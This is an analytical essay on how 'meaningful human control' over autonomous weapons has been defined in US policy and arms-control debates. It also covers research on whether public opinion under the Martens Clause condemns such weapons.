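Roff and Moyes think legal compliance is not enough, because the law does not specify how large an "attack" can be. A government could call a week of strikes across a province one attack and point to the officer who authorised it.

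Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives an example where this matters. The US Air Force is developing "collaborative combat aircraft", drones that fly alongside a human pilot who oversees their use of force. Horowitz imagines a later version that a commander sends into an active war zone to destroy enemy bombers. The drones identify the bombers and launch missiles at them without further human approval. Horowitz holds that the commander has supplied the human judgement by authorising the mission and is accountable for what follows. Under Roff and Moyes's rule, the drones would need a new order before moving on to a separate attack.

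Horowitz and Scharre could reply that their second component already limits how much a commander may authorise at once. A commander may know enough about an area of sky where only military aircraft fly, but not about a city that drones will patrol for a week. They could add that Roff and Moyes's rule also depends on judgement, since Roff and Moyes admit the boundaries of an attack are unclear. Even so, requiring repeated orders makes someone reassess the situation, whereas the primer's components could leave a commander relying on information that was sufficient when the mission began.

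### Different levels for different weapons

ICRAC published Amoroso and Tamburrini's report, which is more flexible than the 2014 statement. Citing the primer, they accept that applying a strict definition to every weapon could ban systems whose lawfulness nobody had disputed, such as the Phalanx. But they reject the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise enough control while planning an attack, because circumstances may change after launch, especially where civilians are present.

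They give human control three functions, which nearly match the three problems described in the primer. Human control should act as a fail-safe, make it possible to hold someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives. They then adapt five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Who does what | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
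|---|---|---|
| L1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | Software suggests targets and a human chooses | By default |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a human must approve | For targets planned in advance, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| L4 | Software selects and attacks while a human can stop it | For purely defensive systems |
| L5 | Software selects and attacks without further human involvement | Never, unless time and area are so limited that the choice is still reliably the operator's |

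States would have to agree on the exceptions. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm would be a reason for more control. A salvo fired at one specific line of tanks still counts as L1, because the operator has chosen the whole line. The Brimstone's kill box does not qualify, though Amoroso and Tamburrini call it a borderline case.

Horowitz and Scharre could object that the scheme would probably ban the Harpy and the bomber-hunting drones even in an empty area. Any state could also block a new exception in a forum that works by consensus. The levels measure how much a person does, not how well the attack turns out, so a bomber crew that aimed unguided bombs at a city in 1943 had L1 control.

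Amoroso and Tamburrini can easily answer the last point, since the laws of war would still apply at every level. Their scheme is also easier to check than the primer's, because an inspector can find out whether a weapon waits for approval. But approval at L3 may mean only pressing a button when a light goes on. They therefore also require training against automation bias and software that provides explanations of its suggestions that the operator can understand. In 2019 they acknowledged that deep neural networks mostly could not provide such explanations.

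### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

In *Autonomous Weapons at the UN*, Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015) advised CCW delegates to follow their April talks with a closer study of strategic stability, perhaps in a working group. On 15 April CNAS presented the three components to the delegates but declined to recommend them. CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) describes how people control weapons now, and leaves states to decide whether the concept is "useful or necessary" and whether the CCW should adopt it. Just Security's *Defining “Meaningful Human Control” Over Autonomous Weapons*, a short version of the primer, calls the components "merely a starting point".

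American policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz explains that the US government has consistently opposed "meaningful human control" because the phrase implies more supervision than many precision-guided weapons receive, let alone unguided ones. In 2015 he had argued that people did have meaningful control over such weapons. His view has changed less than this suggests, because he takes "human judgment" to mean an informed human decision before the use of force that ensures accountability and compliance with the law, which is close to the primer's first two components. The third component resembles the directive's requirements for testing, training and safety features, which the primer lists, so American policy in effect already met Horowitz and Scharre's definition of the campaigners' phrase.

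Article 36 wrote in 2014 that "appropriate" and "human judgement" could express the same idea, so it might not object to the different wording. The disagreement is about whether a commander's decision to authorise a mission is enough human control.

The revised directive took effect on 25 January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, writes in *NOTEWORTHY* that it was the first major update since 2012. The Pentagon has to review its directives every ten years, and some of the text was out of date. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* gives the example of an under secretary whose post no longer existed. The department had also adopted principles for AI, and jamming in Ukraine had strengthened the case for autonomy.

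The revision was otherwise modest. It kept the standard of human judgement and did not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. Some autonomous weapons must pass two extra reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before use in the field. Non-lethal weapons and systems that defend bases and ships are exempt from these reviews. The directive does not use the phrase "human in the loop", and Horowitz says this was deliberate. He thinks the phrase wrongly suggests that someone supervises a weapon continuously, when even many ordinary missiles are not supervised that way.

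It is unclear how much of the 2023 text of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons still stands. On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security, which EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticises for paying "lip service" to civil liberties. The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and called for annual reviews. Because it ordered an update, not a repeal, the United States should still have a directive, though perhaps with different wording.

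Congress may also write the standard into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and make the review process law. The phrase has lacked a clear definition, so the bill lists what systems must have, including human supervision, a means of intervention or termination, and records of how they select targets. Read literally, this comes close to the power to abort that ICRAC wanted and the primer considered unrealistic. A missile without a data link probably could not comply. Congress had not settled the bill by 22 October, when Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for robust safeguards in it.

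### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, partly because Anthropic did not want its models to power "fully autonomous weapons". They also disagreed about domestic surveillance. Horowitz told Schneider that he had no problem with Anthropic's position, but that the phrase did everybody "a disservice" because nobody knew what it meant. The word "fully" might exclude a ship-defense system like the Phalanx in automatic mode, because an operator can switch it off, or it might only add emphasis. A company that refuses to supply such weapons needs to know whether its refusal covers ship defense. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) also sees a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

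Horowitz agreed with Anthropic that language models were not ready for autonomous weapons. It is hard to know how to test them for uses where errors can kill, and he could hardly imagine one passing the Pentagon's review. He thought the dispute was unnecessary because, as far as he knew, the Pentagon had not asked for such a weapon.

He was also fairly sympathetic to a distinction between models that run in the cloud and models that run on the weapon. An autonomous weapon generally has to work without a data link, so it cannot use a model in the cloud. A company that offers its models only through the cloud therefore stays out of autonomous weapons, at least with current technology. But its models could still help choose targets. If a cloud model listed targets for ordinary guided missiles and an officer approved each one without checking, every weapon would still be semi-autonomous, even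 though the officer was only pressing a button.

Schneider asked what besides the directive keeps humans involved, since the government had discarded many Biden-era rules. Horowitz replied that the directive covers how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons, while human involvement in the use of force rests on the law of war and separate Pentagon guidance connected to it. These require commanders to tell soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. His answer seems to conflict with his 2025 article, which cites the directive's requirement for human judgement, but the two are consistent if the directive requires weapons that allow commanders to use their judgement and the law requires commanders to use it. His answer is close to the primer's first reading, that human control is a way of complying with existing law.

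Schneider objected that this assumes a Pentagon that obeys the law. He asked what use the rules would be if the defence secretary told commanders to kill everyone on a boat and no inspector general was left to investigate. Horowitz answered that this might be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, but it would not be a problem with AI or an argument about autonomous weapons in particular.

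He is right that a lawless government can do great harm with any weapon, but autonomous weapons could make the problem worse. Soldiers who receive an unlawful order may refuse it or report it. If the order goes to a machine instead, fewer people can do either.

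## Whether the public conscience condemns autonomous weapons

Horowitz set aside the objection that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience in his *Dædalus* essay, but addressed it the same year in a separate article. By then, campaigners had turned the objection into a legal argument for a ban. That argument depends partly on what ordinary people think of the weapons, so political scientists could test it with surveys.

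### The Martens Clause

The Martens Clause is a provision of the laws of war for cases that no treaty covers. Under its 1977 wording, civilians and combatants in such cases keep the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat, proposed the original clause at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 to end a deadlock over the powers of occupying armies. Most treaties that ban weapons now include a version, as does the preamble of the CCW.

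Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a ban on autonomous weapons in *Losing Humanity*. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?*, Human Rights Watch conceded that there was no consensus about machines that kill without supervision, but argued that many people found the idea "shocking and unacceptable" and that states should take this into account. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Fail Key Moral Legal Test* (2018) announced a second report, *Heed the Call*, which based its whole case on the Martens Clause. Human Rights Watch argued that the clause applies to autonomous weapons because no treaty deals specifically with them. It also argued that states should ban the weapons because they would violate the public conscience and the principles of humanity, the latter largely for the reasons behind the dignity argument.

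Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens Clause. On the narrowest reading, it is only a reminder that an act is not lawful just because no treaty forbids it. On the broadest, a weapon that offends the public conscience is illegal for that reason alone. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, that the clause should guide the interpretation of other rules when their meaning is in doubt. As Human Rights Watch reports, the United States told the CCW in 2015 that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon, though it accepted that the clause was relevant to moral discussion.

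Human Rights Watch is asking states to write a new treaty, which they can do for moral reasons alone, so it does not need the broadest reading of the clause. Its precedent is the ban on blinding lasers, which the European Parliament urged states to ratify in 1995, using the language of the clause. But any reading that gives weight to the public conscience requires evidence of what the public thinks, and in 2012 Human Rights Watch had only anecdotes.

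### Carpenter's survey of Americans

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether the revulsion was as widespread as Human Rights Watch claimed. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports her survey of 1,000 Americans, which YouGov conducted in May 2013. She told respondents that several nations were developing robotic weapons that could make targeting and firing decisions "without a human in the loop", and asked how they felt about the trend toward using such weapons in war. Of the respondents, 55% were opposed (39% strongly), 26% were in favour and 18% were not sure. A second question described the campaign for a ban, which 53% supported and 19% opposed.

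Some critics had accused campaigners of frightening people with the phrase "killer robots", so Carpenter used more neutral wording for half of the sample. It made no significant difference. The university's release, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), adds that 73% of active-duty military personnel were opposed. A sample of 1,000 probably included few of them, so this figure is much less certain than the others.

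Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. She reported in Good Authority in 2014 that three of the four most common themes among opponents were humanity, moral conscience and civilians. One opponent wrote that killing "should be subject to conscience which is an attribute machines lack". Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops, and few mentioned foreign civilians. Many who were unsure leaned towards caution.

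These answers are better evidence about conscience than the percentages, but they can be hard to classify. When Carpenter had coded about half of them, the most common response among opponents was that machines cannot match human judgement of a situation. Some of these people may have meant that only a human should decide to kill, while others may just have doubted that the technology works, in which case a better machine could change their minds.

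### Horowitz's experiment

Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested how firm this opposition was. He drew inspiration from a study in which Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that Americans became more willing to use nuclear weapons in some scenarios. One group of respondents answered a question similar to Carpenter's without added context. For other groups, Horowitz varied whether autonomous weapons would protect US troops and whether they were more effective than the alternatives.

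When given no context, 48% of respondents opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support rose when Horowitz presented the weapons as more necessary, and opposition weakened substantially when he described them as more militarily useful than other options. He concluded that public opposition "is contextual" and that it was therefore "too early to argue" that autonomous weapons violate the Martens Clause because the public opposes them.

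Horowitz used a convenience sample of people who were easy to recruit, whereas YouGov had matched Carpenter's respondents to the population. He considers the two baselines similar enough to increase confidence in his experiment. Both show more opponents than supporters, but the gap is 29 percentage points in her survey and only 10 in his. Opponents of the weapons did not have a majority in his sample even before he had said anything in the weapons' favour.

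### What framing can show about conscience

Carpenter responded on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international affairs, and Horowitz replied there the following week. They agree that context changed people's answers but disagree about whether this is relevant to the public conscience.

Carpenter argues that people's unprompted answers are the best guide to what they believe. She writes that Horowitz would have been the first to complain if she had described robots turning on their masters or slaughtering civilians. Horowitz answers that every question frames its subject to some degree. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so an unprompted answer may be only an instinctive reaction, and someone who dislikes all weapons will say they dislike autonomous ones. In a real debate, politicians and campaigners would supply the context. This is a good reason to run the experiment if the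 aim is to predict what the public will think once a government wants the weapons. It is a weaker reason to think the framed answers are closer to people's consciences, since someone who has read one favourable scenario is hardly well informed either.

Carpenter also objects that the scenarios were one-sided. None had the weapons malfunctioning, killing civilians or making war more likely, although her own respondents had raised such worries. Horowitz points out that he told some people the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He left out a scenario in which they were worse because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them, and he expected it only to increase the opposition. He adds that if people had stayed opposed even when the weapons would save American soldiers, that would have been especially strong evidence for her side. This is a fair defence, because a good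 way to test a conviction is to try to shake it. But it means we cannot learn from his experiment where opinion would settle after people had heard both sides.

Carpenter's most important objection is that the clause refers to what people think is right, not what they would accept for an advantage. Some Americans will support torture if a pollster tells them that it works and that a bomb is about to go off, but they may still object to it morally. The nuclear study is an even better example because, as a reader of her post pointed out, 52% of respondents in one scenario would have approved a nuclear strike that killed 25,000 Syrian civilians, although a conventional strike would have killed only 100. It would be odd to infer that such a strike is compatible with the public conscience.

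In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, a longer version of his reply, Horowitz says that he is not a lawyer, but that nothing in the clause limits the public conscience to the kind of beliefs Carpenter has in mind. People can also reach moral conclusions by weighing costs and benefits. He seems right that the line is blurry. Carpenter treats the protection of troops as self-interest, but a citizen may well consider it a moral duty to bring soldiers home alive. It is harder to see a weapon's greater effectiveness alone as a moral reason.

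In the comments under Horowitz's post, Carpenter said she did not object to survey experiments in themselves. She agreed that it might be too early to invoke the clause for other reasons, such as the lack of surveys outside the United States. But she argued that Horowitz had asked people to think only about short-term military necessity, and so to "turn their consciences off" while they answered.

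Horowitz says that he never claimed to measure the public conscience and that in his paper he takes no side on a ban. His conclusion is narrower than Carpenter suggests. He argued that existing opposition was not enough to show that the public conscience condemns autonomous weapons, but he did not argue that it accepts them.

### From opinion to a legal claim

The experiment shows that public opinion can change. To invoke the clause, campaigners need to show that people around the world condemn the weapons on moral grounds, and that this is more than a first impression. Horowitz's results cast doubt on whether the condemnation would last but do not refute it, because people can condemn something and still be persuaded to accept it. Carpenter's survey is good evidence that many Americans had moral objections in 2013, but 55% in one country does not establish that people around the world share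 them.

By 2018 Human Rights Watch had accepted much of this. *Heed the Call* cites Carpenter's survey but concedes that polls alone are not enough to measure the public conscience, because the questions can influence the answers and people may answer without moral reflection. It therefore adds the views of experts and governments. More than 3,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter calling for a ban, and more than 160 religious leaders had signed another. The signatories had presumably thought about the matter more than the average respondent, but people who sign open letters are not a representative sample of experts.

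Only 26 states supported a ban at that time. Human Rights Watch argues that the much wider agreement on keeping human control over force is effectively agreement to ban weapons that lack such control. That conclusion is hasty, because governments disagree about whether a commander's decision to authorise a mission is enough control.

### Later polls

Human Rights Watch published the results of a larger poll in 2019. Stop Killer Robots had commissioned the market research company Ipsos to ask people in 26 countries how they felt about the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war. In the survey, conducted in December 2018, 61% were opposed, 22% were in favour and 17% were unsure. Opposition was highest in Turkey, at 78%, and was 52% in the United States. Ipsos (2019) gives the total sample as 18,795 and reports an exception in India, where 50% were in favour and 37% were opposed.

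This partly answers the complaint that the evidence was only American. Human Rights Watch also thought opposition had hardened, because a similar poll in 23 countries in January 2017 had found 56% opposed. But in less than two years opposition had risen by 24 points in China and fallen by 10 in Russia, which suggests that opinions were not settled.

Ipsos also asked opponents for their reasons, and 66% of them said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. That is about 40% of everyone surveyed, a large share but not a majority. This figure is closer to what the clause is about than the overall level of opposition.

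*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, conducted in January 2026. Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention". The autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint only in Britain.

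People who rejected lethal autonomy on principle were less likely to accept this system, but this objection was almost unrelated to their support for military AI overall. Even for the autonomous system, the belief that AI benefits society predicted people's answers about four times as strongly as the objection did. Part of the contrast with the 2018 poll may come from the wording, since a defence system sounds more like the Phalanx than like a drone that hunts people. Jungherr and colleagues expect principled opposition to matter more for an offensive weapon.

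### Why people object

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, varied the danger to civilians, which Carpenter had criticised Horowitz for leaving out. They asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations force that had found a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. The commander could attack it with a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. A control group read nothing about each drone's risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, while other groups read that the risks were equal or that the remote-controlled drone's risk was higher.

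In the control group, 7% preferred the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it doubled when the risks were equal, and rose another tenfold when the remote-controlled drone was modestly more likely to hit civilians. These ratios imply support of roughly 13% and 60%. Increasing the autonomous drone's advantage beyond that had no significant effect.

A separate sample of 300 people helps explain the low starting point. Without any information, they put the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the one with a human pilot. Much of the aversion therefore seems to come from a belief that machines make more mistakes. But most people still preferred the human pilot when the risks were equal, so that belief cannot be the whole explanation.

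Two other common objections, about accountability and human dignity, had less influence. Telling people that officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths did not significantly increase support for the autonomous drone. People who cared more about dignity were less likely to choose it, but many still did when it was safer for civilians. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two drones, although 41% thought that death by computer program was less ethical.

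This study is more relevant to the clause than Horowitz's, because sparing civilians is clearly a moral reason. But none of its scenarios makes the autonomous drone the more dangerous option, and people can choose one drone over another without condemning either. People might also have been more permissive because the enemy were insurgents. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested this in a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, reported in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* Information about risk affected people similarly in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

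Opposition to autonomous weapons may not fade as people learn more about AI. *Adopting AI* (2023) compares American attitudes in 2018 and 2020. People who knew more about AI were more likely to support each autonomous application in the study except weapons, and opposition to military uses grew slightly over the period. This is evidence against the idea that people object to autonomous weapons mainly because the technology is unfamiliar.

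Horowitz has since studied people's moral reasons directly, which is close to what Carpenter had asked for. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) sort attitudes by whether people hold them with moral conviction and whether the attitudes concern the weapons' inherent nature or their results. Using two national surveys, they find that moral conviction is common but that opponents differ in their reasons, and that some attitudes depend on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Someone who objects because the weapons would kill too many civilians is following their conscience as much as someone who thinks no machine should ever kill, but only the first would have a reason to change their mind if the weapons became safer for civilians than soldiers are.
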